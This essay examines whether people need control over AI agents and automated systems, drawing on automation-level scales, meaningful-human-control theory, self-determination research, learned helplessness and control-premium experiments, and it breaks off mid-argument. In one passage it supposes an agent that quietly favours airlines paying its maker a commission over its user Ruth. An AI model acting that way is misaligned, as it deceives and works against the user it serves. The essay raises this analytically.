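# Whether People Need Control over Automated Systems, and How Automation Can Leave It to Them

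## What it means to control an automated system

Automation means giving machines work that people would otherwise do. For a long time this work was mostly physical or clerical, and people still made the choices. A washing machine cleans clothes, but somebody decides which clothes and when. Computers then began to make choices as well, from the route a driver follows to the loans a bank approves. A more recent development is the AI agent, an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal a person has set. Delegation means handing a task or a decision to another person or a machine. It used to require an employee or a willing friend, but people can now delegate to software they subscribe to.

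Most writing about human control of automated systems concerns the systems' mistakes. A more personal question is whether people lose anything by letting a system decide for them when it decides as well as they would, or better. Answering it requires first defining control, a word that covers several different things.

Suppose a woman named Ruth gives an AI agent access to her email, calendar, bank account and clinic's website. The agent answers routine messages, books her travel, pays her bills, moves money into savings and makes her medical appointments, all competently. Her sister is getting married in Lisbon in June, and Ruth has to get there.

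Ruth could book the flight herself, comparing fares and typing in her card number. Or she could take part in the task by giving the agent her dates and rejecting the flight that leaves at five in the morning, while the agent does everything else. A person can also hold the decision right, which is the recognised power to settle a question, whoever carries the decision out. Ruth holds the decision right over her flight if her word on it is final, even if she never sees a booking page. A clerk who books the flights that a manager has picked does all of the work without holding the decision right.

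A veto gives Ruth less control than a decision right. She can stop the agent from buying a particular ticket, but the agent still determines which tickets she sees, and after refusing four in a row she may accept the fifth out of fatigue. Ruth may also have the power to end the arrangement by taking back the passwords and running her own affairs again. She could let the agent settle everything for years and still be able to dismiss it at any time.

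The law has long experience with arrangements of this kind. A power of attorney, the document by which one person lets another act for them, hands over control only in writing, to a named person, within limits, and in a form that the giver can take back. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability for advanced AI, argues that control handed to an agent today has none of these four features. That is too strong for Ruth, who can presumably change her passwords. But the paper also describes an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running, waking on a schedule or a trigger to read new information and act, and somebody who has forgotten giving the instruction will not think to withdraw it. In a 2026 survey that the paper cites, 82 per cent of organisations had discovered agents at work without anyone's approval, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. (The survey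 was for a vendor of control tools, and the paper itself treats the figures as rough.)

A person can have any of these powers without having effective control. Ruth has effective control over a matter only if choosing differently would change the outcome and she knows enough to make use of that. An approval button does not give her effective control if the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket, or if she presses it forty times each morning without knowing what she is approving. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people direct AI language models, adds that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI has produced does not by itself give a person control over the action that follows. For example, Ruth approves a draft email accepting a meeting on Thursday at ten. Her approval settles the wording of the email, but not whether the agent then cancels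 the clinic visit she had at the same time. She may well feel in charge throughout, but that feeling, called the sense of agency, does not prove that she is.

### Levels of automation

Engineers tried early on to put the division of work between people and computers on a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. The list below gives the levels in the wording that later became standard, with Ruth's flight in place of the underwater vehicle.

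| Level | What the agent does about the flight |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; Ruth does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the available flights |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Books the suggested flight if Ruth approves |
| 6 | Gives Ruth a limited time to veto, then books |
| 7 | Books, then always tells Ruth |
| 8 | Books, and tells Ruth only if she asks |
| 9 | Books, and tells Ruth only if it decides to |
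| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring Ruth |

The scale is useful for showing how much changes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 nothing happens while Ruth is asleep, and at level 6 she wakes up with a ticket. But the scale also combines different kinds of things in a single ranking. Levels 2 to 4 concern who comes up with the options, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system tells Ruth afterwards.

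*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale of automation with four, one for each function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

Ruth's agent reads every email and ranks it by urgency, so acquisition and analysis are almost wholly automatic, but Ruth picks the reply. The agent performs all four functions for the electricity bill. For her health, it fetches test results and books the slot she has chosen, but it leaves the interpretation to her doctor and the decision to her. Four functions across these three parts of her life make twelve settings, and no single level describes them. Averaging the settings would hide who decides, because an agent that gathers all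 the information and leaves every decision to Ruth could get the same average as one that has her gather the information and then decides for her.

The functions also affect one another. If the agent shows Ruth only three of thirty clinics, it has already done most of the deciding, even though she holds the decision right over the appointment. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing it. For example, checking forty replies is a different job from writing ten.

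Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than expected. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the remark and criticizes the use of a single scale, which implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman thinks this idea has misled designers for decades, including the American car engineers who adopted a six-level scale for self-driving. The alternative is to treat automation and human control as two separate dimensions. An airbag is highly automatic and leaves the driver no control, because there is no time to exercise any. Playing the piano involves little automation and a lot of human control, and few pianists would want it automated, since they play for the sake of playing. A surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control over the incision than bare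 hands would.

The surgical robot shows that more automation does not always mean less human control. Some of Shneiderman's other examples are weaker. Users of lifts, cameras and home appliances may feel that they are operating these devices, but that feeling doesn't show how much control they have. Adding control as a second dimension also still leaves a good deal out. Two agents could be equally automatic and offer Ruth the same buttons from day to day, even though she can dismiss one tonight and her health insurer obliges her to use the other.

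### Meaningful human control

Another way of thinking about control starts from responsibility and comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once somebody has launched them. Critics objected that such weapons could not make the distinctions that the laws of war require, that no machine should have power over life and death, and that nobody would be answerable when a weapon committed what would otherwise be a crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with making human control central to the debate through a series of papers calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Governments took up the phrase well before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. It remains central to weapons policy,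 and Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, still calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert such control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based their theory of such control on work in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

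Under the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts of the situation. A system responds to reasons, in this sense, if it would have behaved differently had the reasons been different. Good results are not enough to establish this. In one example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without fail, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

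Ruth's agent can go wrong in the same way. For two years it has declined every weekday evening invitation, and Ruth has been happy with each refusal because she had to fetch her son from swimming. When her son learns to drive, she no longer has that reason to refuse, but the agent keeps declining because it had only learned to refuse evening invitations. It made no mistakes until that week, even though it was never tracking her reason.

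*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a "Secretary Agent" that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Such an agent can respond perfectly to its user's immediate reasons, such as the intention to send this draft, and still fail to respond to wider ones, such as the commitment to keep unpublished work confidential. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so the paper proposes that the user set rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand and revise them after inspecting the results. The same problem can arise with Ruth's finances. Her spending over a year may be nothing like the way she meant to live, even if each payment is exactly the one she would have made.

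The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. In Ruth's case, the developer might know that the agent misreads cancellation terms but assume that customers check them. Ruth accepts responsibility for her bookings but believes that the agent reads the small print better than she does. The condition is not met, because neither of them has both kinds of understanding.

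Neither condition requires Ruth to press a button. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before each attack, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can control events remote from them in time and space, provided that the machine, the training and the institutions are right. If that is true of weapons, it is also true of buying plane tickets, and standing instructions could give Ruth as much control in this sense as approving every purchase.

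For someone in Ruth's position, though, the account leaves a large gap, because it does not settle whose reasons the system has to track. A system can be under meaningful human control while it responds to its designers or to legislators instead of its user, and even while it serves bad ends. Suppose that the agent favours airlines that pay its maker a commission. It responds to the maker's reasons, and a manager at the company understands exactly what it does and who will be angry about it. The agent is therefore under human control, but Ruth does not control it. One could reply that a commission is not a *relevant* moral reason. The account has room for that reply, but the reply depends on a judgement about whose reasons ought to count, which the two conditions do not supply.

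### Control as protection and control as a good

The concept's original purpose helps explain the gap. The weapons debate is about protecting people from machines and from those who use them, and so is much of the law on AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Baum and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce risk while a system is running. On that view, oversight is valuable only for the harm it prevents, so there is no case for having a reviewer who catches no errors or introduces new ones.

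Control can be good for the person who has it even when it prevents no errors. Ruth might want to choose her sister's wedding present herself even if the agent would choose a better one. Safety can also require that people have less control. Shneiderman mentions devices that keep drunk drivers from starting their cars, and interlocks that keep pilots from engaging reverse thrust before the plane is on the ground. A bank that freezes Ruth's transfer to a swindler protects her by taking a decision away from her. Control for safety and control for the person's own sake are hard to separate because the same device can serve both purposes. A checkpoint, where an agent stops until a person approves, changes or rejects its next step, may catch a mistake and may also leave Ruth a choice she wanted to make.

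Many philosophers would locate the good in personal autonomy, which means living by one's own values and decisions. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, describe it as self-government and distinguish its local form from its global form. A woman who runs her own life, but whose employer ignores her wishes about projects, has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy at work. A woman whose community fixes her whole role, but lets her choose how to fulfil it, has only local autonomy. Autonomy is not the same as doing everything oneself, so Ruth gives up at most some local autonomy by handing over her flights. If she spends the free evening on something she cares about, she may govern her life better than before.

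Philosophers disagree about what would take away a person's autonomy. John Christman holds that people are autonomous if they can form values and act on them, and would not feel alienated from those values after sustained reflection on how they acquired them. Marina Oshana thinks this leaves out power. She gives the example of a wife who has thought about her subservience, values it and enjoys her life, but has no say in important family decisions and no means of changing her situation. Oshana holds that the wife lacks autonomy because she has no effective control over how she lives. Now suppose Ruth is delighted to have the agent run everything but could no longer take any of it back. Christman could count her as autonomous, and on his view the power to end the arrangement is at best a useful safeguard. Oshana considers that power part of autonomy. She writes about marriages and institutions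 rather than software, but she would presumably ask what the agent's maker could do to Ruth if it wished.

### Preferring control, needing it and having reason to want it

Arguments about automation can easily confuse three independent claims: that people prefer control, that they need it (going without it harms them), and that they have good reason to want it. For example, sailors on long voyages needed vitamin C without having heard of it, and a gambler can prefer to make one more bet without needing to, even with good reason to stop.

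To show that people prefer control, researchers have to look at what people choose, and ideally at what they give up for it, since anyone can tell a survey that they like to be in charge. Researchers also have to rule out other explanations. Ruth may book her own flight simply because she expects to find a cheaper one. The control premium is the amount she gives up beyond what the results of deciding are worth to her, and only this amount shows that she wants to decide for its own sake.

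To show that people need control, researchers would have to compare people who have it with people who lack it, hold the other results equal, and find that those without it fare worse, including those who were happy to hand it over. They would also have to specify how much control they mean, and over what. A finding about people who control almost nothing in their lives would not show that Ruth suffers from letting an agent pick her seat.

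Experiments alone cannot establish that people have good reason to want control. That also requires an argument about what control is worth, and the argument must account for people who do not want it. Rubel and colleagues describe an employee whose boss keeps promoting others to management because this employee is too useful in their current job, and who comes to think that the management jobs were unattractive anyway. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one formed in response to limited options. After five years with the agent, Ruth might say that she never liked dealing with money. That may be true, or she may have forgotten how to do it and come to accept that. She could be content in either case, so a survey that found most users of AI agents content would not show that they have no reason to want more control. Wanting control does not show that a person has good reason to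 want it either, since someone who learned early to distrust every helper may insist on making decisions that do them no good.

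## Whether control is a psychological need

If control is a psychological need, Ruth could be worse off for handing her affairs to the agent even though she is glad she did. In psychology, a basic need must be universal and must cause harm when it goes unmet. According to *Studying Motivation in ADHD*, which applies the leading theory of needs, people benefit from having such a need met even if neither they nor their culture values it. *Basic Psychological Needs Theory*, a review chapter, sets out nine criteria for a basic need and notes that the existence of psychological needs has been more controversial than that of physical needs.

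### Effectance, competence and autonomy

Robert White's *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959) presents an early version of the idea. Psychologists at the time explained most behaviour by drives, such as hunger, which an animal acts to reduce. White argued that drives could not easily explain why monkeys take mechanical puzzles apart without a reward, or why babies who have eaten and slept keep dropping spoons. He proposed a separate motive to have an effect on the world, called effectance, and thought that acting on it brings a feeling of efficacy. Because this feeling is rewarding in itself, children practise skills long before they have a use for them.

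Effectance is about causing things and doesn't require choice, so a child can enjoy a puzzle that somebody else picked. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan gave choice a larger role in self-determination theory, which started as a narrow theory of intrinsic motivation, or doing something for its own sake, and grew into a general theory of motivation and wellness (Ryan and Deci, 2019). In an early experiment, Deci paid some students to solve puzzles and found that they later spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students who had never been paid. He thought the paid students had come to feel that they were doing the puzzles for the money.

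The theory now has three basic needs. Competence is the need to feel effective, and is close to White's effectance. Relatedness is the need for connection with other people. Autonomy is the need to feel that one's actions are willing and one's own. Researchers usually measure all three by questionnaire. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of AI oversight work, includes one with items on whether people feel "free to decide for myself how to live my life" and whether they often do not feel very capable.

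Like the philosophers, Deci and Ryan distinguish autonomy from independence. *Young University Students' Academic Self-Regulation Profiles and Their Associated Procrastination* describes people who "willingly comply or wholeheartedly consent" as acting autonomously, and the idea for the action can come from somebody else. A man of eighty who asks his daughter to manage his money because he trusts her and would rather garden has autonomy in this sense. His neighbour, whose daughter took over his account without asking, does not, although neither man now makes any financial decisions.

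Ruth can therefore delegate autonomously. If she hands over her bills because she has better things to do, and would still do so after thinking about it, she has lost no autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense. A colleague whose employer makes her use the same agent with the same settings may have lost a good deal. Counting the decisions an agent makes does not show whether it has harmed anyone's autonomy, so a scale of automation does not also measure how far people's need for autonomy is unmet.

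The need for competence is harder to meet when work is delegated. Ruth chose to let the agent handle her money, but that choice doesn't make her good with money, and she cannot feel effective at work she no longer does. The theory doesn't require her to get that feeling from paying bills, and she may get it from her job or from singing in a choir. But someone who willingly delegated most of what they were good at could still lack it.

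People also might not notice that a need is unfulfilled. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) describe new measures that distinguish needs that are frustrated from needs that are only unfulfilled. An agent that overrules Ruth frustrates her need for autonomy, while one that does everything for her could leave her need for competence unfulfilled without making her feel like a failure. A survey with questions only about pressure and failure would miss the unfulfilled need.

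Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, surveyed people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States to test whether the needs are universal. In all four countries, satisfaction of each need predicted well-being and frustration of each predicted ill-being, even among people who had little desire to have the needs met, as one would expect if the needs are real. But the evidence is self-reported, and someone in a good mood may rate both their freedom and their life highly. Some of the questions also come close to asking about well-being directly. The questionnaire in the oversight study, for example, measures competence partly by whether people feel a sense of accomplishment most days, which one would expect to go along with feeling well. The needs in the theory are also experiences, so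 a person could satisfy them without effective control. None of this evidence shows what happens to people when somebody gives them control or takes it away.

### The nursing-home experiment

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) suspected that nursing-home residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing to decide. On the fourth floor of a home in Connecticut, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, gave them each a plant to look after, and let them choose which of two nights to see a film. On the second floor, the administrator told residents that the staff were responsible for them. Nurses watered these residents' plants, and the staff chose their film night. Three weeks later, the researchers judged that 93 per cent of the first group had improved overall and that 71 per cent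 of the second had become more debilitated.

When Rodin and Langer went back after eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents on the fourth floor had died, and 13 of the 44 on the second. They published a test statistic of 3.14, which would have made chance a very unlikely explanation, but they had miscalculated. The correct figure is 1.74, as the psychologist Christopher Green pointed out on a teaching mailing list after going back to the original correction (Green, 2014). That gives a p-value of .08, so a gap at least this large would turn up about eight times in a hundred even if the treatment did nothing. Green also ran a more common test on the same deaths and got 2.84, below the usual threshold of 3.84 for statistical significance.

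Rodin and Langer conceded in the correction that the result was "only marginally significant", but few people seem to have read it. The psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the plant study and six of the correction, according to McKnight's, in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*

The experiment had problems besides the arithmetic. Langer and Rodin randomly assigned whole floors, not individual residents, to the treatments, so the effects of a kinder nurse or a flu outbreak on one floor could be mistaken for effects of control. The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, records a sample of 45 and a non-response rate of 51 per cent. The treatment also combined choice with responsibility and encouragement, and Coyne thinks changes in health-related behaviour could explain any benefit. The residents may well have needed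 more control over their days, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Learned helplessness

Experiments on animals have isolated the effect of control much better. In the 1960s, graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania noticed that dogs which had received unavoidable shocks later failed to escape other shocks, although they only had to jump over a small hurdle. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how Seligman and Maier worked out why. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Seligman and Maier paired each of them with a dog in a second group, whose shocks started and stopped at the same moments whatever it did. A third group received no shocks. Most of the dogs that had been unable to stop the shocks later failed to learn to jump the hurdle, while the dogs in the other two groups learned it well. The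 two shocked groups had received identical shocks, so only control could explain the difference between them.

Seligman and Maier also gave control an exact definition. An animal controls an outcome if at least one of its actions changes how likely the outcome is:

P(outcome | action) ≠ P(outcome | no action)

If the two probabilities are equal for every action, the animal has no control. This matches the first half of effective control. Seligman and Maier argued that the helpless dogs had learned that the probabilities were equal, expected them to stay equal, and stopped trying.

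On this theory the pain was incidental, and Seligman and Maier predicted that food would also interfere with later learning if it arrived regardless of what an animal did. This prediction applies to Ruth more directly than the shocks do, because a competent agent that looks after her whatever she does is a lot like free food. If the original theory were right, being well looked after could itself teach her to stop trying.

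Maier and Seligman reversed the theory in 2016, according to *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex*. They now think that passivity is the default response to a long series of shocks and that control is what animals learn. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, part of the brainstem, and these neurons increase fear and inhibit escape. If the animal can end the shock, its medial prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets the neurons. Researchers have produced the same passivity in rats without shock by activating the neurons with drugs, and have prevented it by blocking them.

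Control does not protect against every effect of shock. Baratta and colleagues list several that are just as large when the animal can stop the shock, including the release of stress hormones and a reduced preference for sugar.

According to the revised theory, control protects an animal from some of the effects of a bad experience. The theory gives no particular reason to expect harm when an animal lacks control over something pleasant. So having an agent book good flights for Ruth isn't much like being shocked. Having an automated system keep refusing her benefits claim, whatever documents she sent, would be more like it.

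There is still an argument against delegating every difficulty. Dogs that had first learned to stop shocks could later withstand shocks they could not stop, and in rats (mostly males), learning control changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later adversity. A reasonable guess from these animal studies is that people who never have to deal with anything difficult might miss out on this protection.

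### People working with AI

In 2025 Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues published four experiments on generative AI, with 3,500 participants, in *Scientific Reports*. The experiments closely resemble Deci's puzzle experiment. According to *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), participants did two workplace writing tasks, such as drafting an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others worked alone on both. Among those who had used ChatGPT, intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent and boredom rose by 20 per cent.

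The researchers attribute the drop in motivation to people feeling disconnected from a task when they are not fully in charge of the result. But the drop came on the second task, when people were fully in charge again. A simpler explanation is that writing unaided may seem tedious by contrast after using ChatGPT.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, varied control more directly. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and then, on another day, a second story with ChatGPT. Some students could only approve or reject what ChatGPT produced, from the first idea to the final edit. Others supplied the idea and outline and left the drafting and editing to ChatGPT, and a third group worked with it throughout. The approve-only students were the least satisfied, and one reported feeling "super removed from the content of the story". Their rating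 of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. Every student had a veto, so a veto alone was evidently not enough to make people feel involved.

It is less clear how much of this was due to lost control. The approve-only stories were worse on some measures of quality, and people tend to be less satisfied with worse work. The fall in flexibility was also not reliably larger than the change in the other groups.

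In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, 2026), 470 people either wrote their own goals or received goals that a language model had written from their personal reflections. The model's goals were much better by the usual criteria, such as being specific and measurable, but people felt less committed to them. After two weeks, 46.6 per cent of those given the model's goals had acted on two or more, compared with 72.8 per cent of those who wrote their own. Poor goal quality therefore cannot explain the difference. The sense of ownership fell most among people with little confidence in their own abilities, and Chi thinks they are also the most likely to ask AI for help. The result fits Deci and Ryan's account of autonomy rather well, because a goal that people have not made their own does little to motivate them. It does not show that people would have been worse off with an agent that carried out goals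 they had written.

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) found a similar gap in creative work. It asked 201 Americans, all regular AI users, to recall something they had made alone and something they had made with AI. Their average intrinsic motivation was 4.93 out of 7 for the solo work and 4.08 for the AI-assisted work, and a second study with 250 people in Britain gave much the same result. But the participants had chosen when to use AI. If people tend to use it for projects they care less about, the gap would appear even if AI had no effect on motivation.

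Studies of students have mostly found the opposite. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, combined 42 studies with 6,059 participants and found that generative AI raised motivation by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on average. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), students who were asked about their basic needs reported that chatbots helped most with feeling less incompetent, more moderately with autonomy, and least with relatedness.

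These results are compatible with the others if what matters is who does the work. A tutor explains an exercise and leaves the student to do it, so a better tutor makes the student more capable, whereas a ghostwriter does the exercise for the student. The software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) had used AI more like a ghostwriter, and described the resulting work as empty and hollow. One recalled, "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did". The paper interprets these accounts as evidence that both their autonomy and their competence had suffered, but some of them were also overwhelmed by deadlines, which would probably have made the coursework unpleasant even without AI.

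The average in Fang and colleagues' analysis also offers only limited reassurance, because about 94 per cent of the variation between the studies reflected real differences in their effects rather than chance. In one ten-week study, students who learned English with ChatGPT ended up less motivated than those who learned without it.

### Too much choice, other people's choices and relief

Choice can be unpleasant, which seems odd if people need control. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), shoppers came across a tasting table with either 24 jams or 6. About 3 per cent of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the small one. Later experiments on this effect, known as choice overload, have had mixed results. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined 50 of them and found an average effect of almost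 zero. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) replied that choice overload does occur when options are hard to compare or when people don't know what they like.

Even where choice overload is real, it shows only that more options don't always mean more control. If the agent uses Ruth's criteria to cut thirty clinics to three, she may have more effective control over her choice, because she can learn enough about three clinics to choose well.

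The cultural objection is stronger. Iyengar and Lepper (1999) gave word puzzles to children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Anglo-American children did best on puzzles they had chosen themselves, while Asian-American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen for them. This result is inconsistent with a universal need to make one's own choices, but not with a need for autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, since a child can willingly adopt her mother's choice. Asian-American children did not respond in the same way when a stranger chose. Much seems to depend on who chooses, and it is unclear whether people will come to see an AI agent as more like a mother or a stranger.

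People can also be relieved to have somebody else decide. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar (2009) interviewed parents whose newborn babies had died after the withdrawal of life support. In the United States the parents had usually made the decision, and in France the doctors had. The American parents had more negative feelings about the decision afterwards, so it would be unreasonable to say that the French parents had been deprived of something they needed.

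Relief from smaller burdens may also take something away, however. Researchers at Penn State and the University of Southern California had 270 professionals complete writing tasks similar to their ordinary work. Copying AI-generated answers reduced their feeling of ownership by nearly 20 per cent and the meaningfulness of the work by about 10 per cent, while people who used AI to develop their own ideas had scores similar to those who worked without it. But HR Dive reports that copying also made the tasks more enjoyable and left people more satisfied with the outcome, so measuring enjoyment alone would have missed the loss. A defender of the need claim would expect this, since people can like going without something they need. A sceptic could reply that finding a writing test slightly less meaningful is hardly harm, and I think that's a reasonable objection on the present evidence.

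Self-determination theorists can also easily answer every objection in this group by saying that people who are happy to give up a choice have done so autonomously. That may be right, but no result could count against the theory if contented delegators always count as autonomous and unhappy ones as thwarted. To avoid this, researchers would have to record how willingly people delegate before the outcome is known, then follow them long enough to see who does badly. The experiments in which AI did people's work for them are much shorter, and even Chi's follow-up came after only two weeks.

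### What people need

People probably do not need to make each of their decisions themselves. Children can thrive when their mothers choose for them, and grieving parents can be better off when they do not have to make the decision. People may still want to make decisions they do not need to make, and some will pay a control premium to do so.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people need to be able to go along willingly with how their lives are run, to be good at something, and, when things go badly, to be able to do something about it. The third need has the best experimental support, though most of that comes from rats. The support for the first two is broader but relies heavily on self-reports.

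On this version, Ruth can let the agent handle her bills, flights and most of her email and still have everything she needs. She should worry if it starts doing things she objects to and cannot stop, or if she can no longer name anything she does well herself.

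## What people give up in order to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure the control premium by seeing what people will pay to make a decision themselves. People who decide for themselves usually also get more of what they like, so an experimenter has to remove the value of those better results, or measure it and subtract it. The same goes for the effects of what people believe about the other decider and how much they dislike risk. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation, but that doesn't show they would pay to avoid it.

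### Comparing the gambles that people accept

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had pairs of participants, mostly students in Zurich, play ten games for money. One player, the principal, began each game with the decision right over a project and could pass that right to the other player, the agent. Whoever held the right chose between two versions of the project and decided how much effort to put in. In most games, one version was better for the principal and the other for the agent. The effort, which the player who chose it paid for, set the percentage chance that the project would succeed.

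Each principal named the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide, without knowing what effort the agent had chosen. If the agent had chosen at least that much, the agent got the decision. Her best strategy was to name the effort at which she would be equally happy to keep the decision or hand it over. If she named a higher one, she might keep a decision she would rather have handed over, and if she named a lower one, she might lose a decision she wanted to keep. Her answer therefore measured her point of indifference, whatever she believed about the agent.

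In one game, a success paid the principal 220 points if she had picked the version and 190 if the agent had picked it. A failure paid her 100. An effort of 60 cost 36 points. Suppose a principal would choose that effort if she kept the decision. Her expected earnings from keeping it are

0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points.

Suppose she also says that she will hand over the decision only if the agent's effort is at least 50. The agent pays for that effort, so her expected earnings at that point are

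0.5 × 190 + 0.5 × 100 = 145 points.

By her own account, she is indifferent between the two, although handing over the decision is worth 9 points more. Those 9 points, 6.6 per cent of what she expects from keeping the decision, are her control premium. If she cared only about her expected earnings, she would have handed over the decision at an effort of 40, where both options are worth 136 points.

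This calculation leaves out her attitude to risk. To include it, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's choices into pairs of lotteries, one for keeping the decision and one for delegating it. They later showed her all the lotteries in random order, without explaining where they came from, and asked for the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. The lotteries no longer involved a choice about who would decide, so a principal who had cared only about results should have valued the two in each pair equally.

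On average, the principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 per cent more. Of the 69 principals, 83 per cent valued them more on average, and 16 per cent valued them less. When Bartling and colleagues compared only the expected earnings, as in the example above, the gap was 7.1 per cent. Risk probably explains much of the difference between 7.1 and 16.7 per cent. A principal who keeps the decision pays for her effort even if the project fails, so the principal in the example could end up with 64 points, but would get at least 100 if she delegated.

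Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because principals saw both lotteries side by side before confirming their choices, and their answers changed from game to game roughly as one would expect from the payoffs. But the decision right let them pick the version, set the effort and affect what someone else earned, and the experiment could not show which of these they valued.

### Choosing between equally good options

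*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) uses a simpler method. If Ruth likes two flights equally, her trip will be just as good whoever chooses, so anything she pays to choose for herself is a control premium.

Freundt and colleagues used lotteries instead of flights. The first lottery always gave a 25 per cent chance of 600 points and a 75 per cent chance of 1,600, so it was worth 1,350 points on average. The second gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize. Over ten choices, a computer adjusted that prize until the person liked both lotteries equally. The person could then choose between these two lotteries at a price, or leave the choice to a stranger whose pay would be the same either way. Some of the prices were negative, meaning that people received a bonus if they chose for themselves.

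The 1,422 participants would pay 67 points on average to choose for themselves, or 5.0 per cent of the first lottery's value. The median was only 12 points, or less than 1 per cent. Just over half (53.8 per cent) would pay to choose, giving up 14 per cent of the lottery's value on average, but 27.1 per cent would pay *not* to choose, giving up 9 per cent. The other 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way.

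The method works only if people were indifferent between the lotteries, since somebody who slightly preferred one would have an ordinary reason to pay to keep the choice. Freundt and colleagues checked this in the 743 people who kept the choice and then had to make it. These people split almost evenly, with 49.3 per cent picking the first lottery. Careless answers do not explain the premium, which averaged 5.6 per cent among the half of the sample whose earlier choices had been most consistent.

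Freundt and colleagues also gave some participants psychologists' questionnaires on autonomy, self-efficacy and the desire for control. The scores were almost unrelated to how much participants would pay to decide for themselves. A person's control premium is therefore a poor measure of whether their need for autonomy is met. Someone who feels quite free may still pay to make a choice or to avoid making it.

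### Refusing a better advisor

People delegated to other people in both of those experiments, but to algorithms in *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017). Fifty participants saw pairs of coloured shapes and earned £10 for picking the better one. The experimenters had told them to look for any rules, but there were none, so everyone was right half the time and a guess was worth £5 on average. Participants could then hand each choice to a computer advisor after seeing how often it was right and what it charged.

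The paper is inconsistent about what an advisor was worth. According to its description of the task, participants paid the fee only if the advisor picked the right shape. An advisor that was right 90 per cent of the time and charged £5 would then be worth 0.9 × (£10 − £5) = £4.50. The paper's example subtracts the fee every time, which gives 0.9 × £10 − £5 = £4. A participant should refuse this advisor on either formula, but the two formulas can lead to different decisions. An advisor that is right 60 per cent of the time and charges £1.50 is worth £5.10 on the first formula, so a participant should accept it, but only £4.50 on the second, so a participant should refuse it.

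The first formula fits the published averages better. On average, the advisors were right 71.83 per cent of the time and charged £3.44. If participants had paid every time, the average advisor would have been worth £3.74, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report an average of £5.

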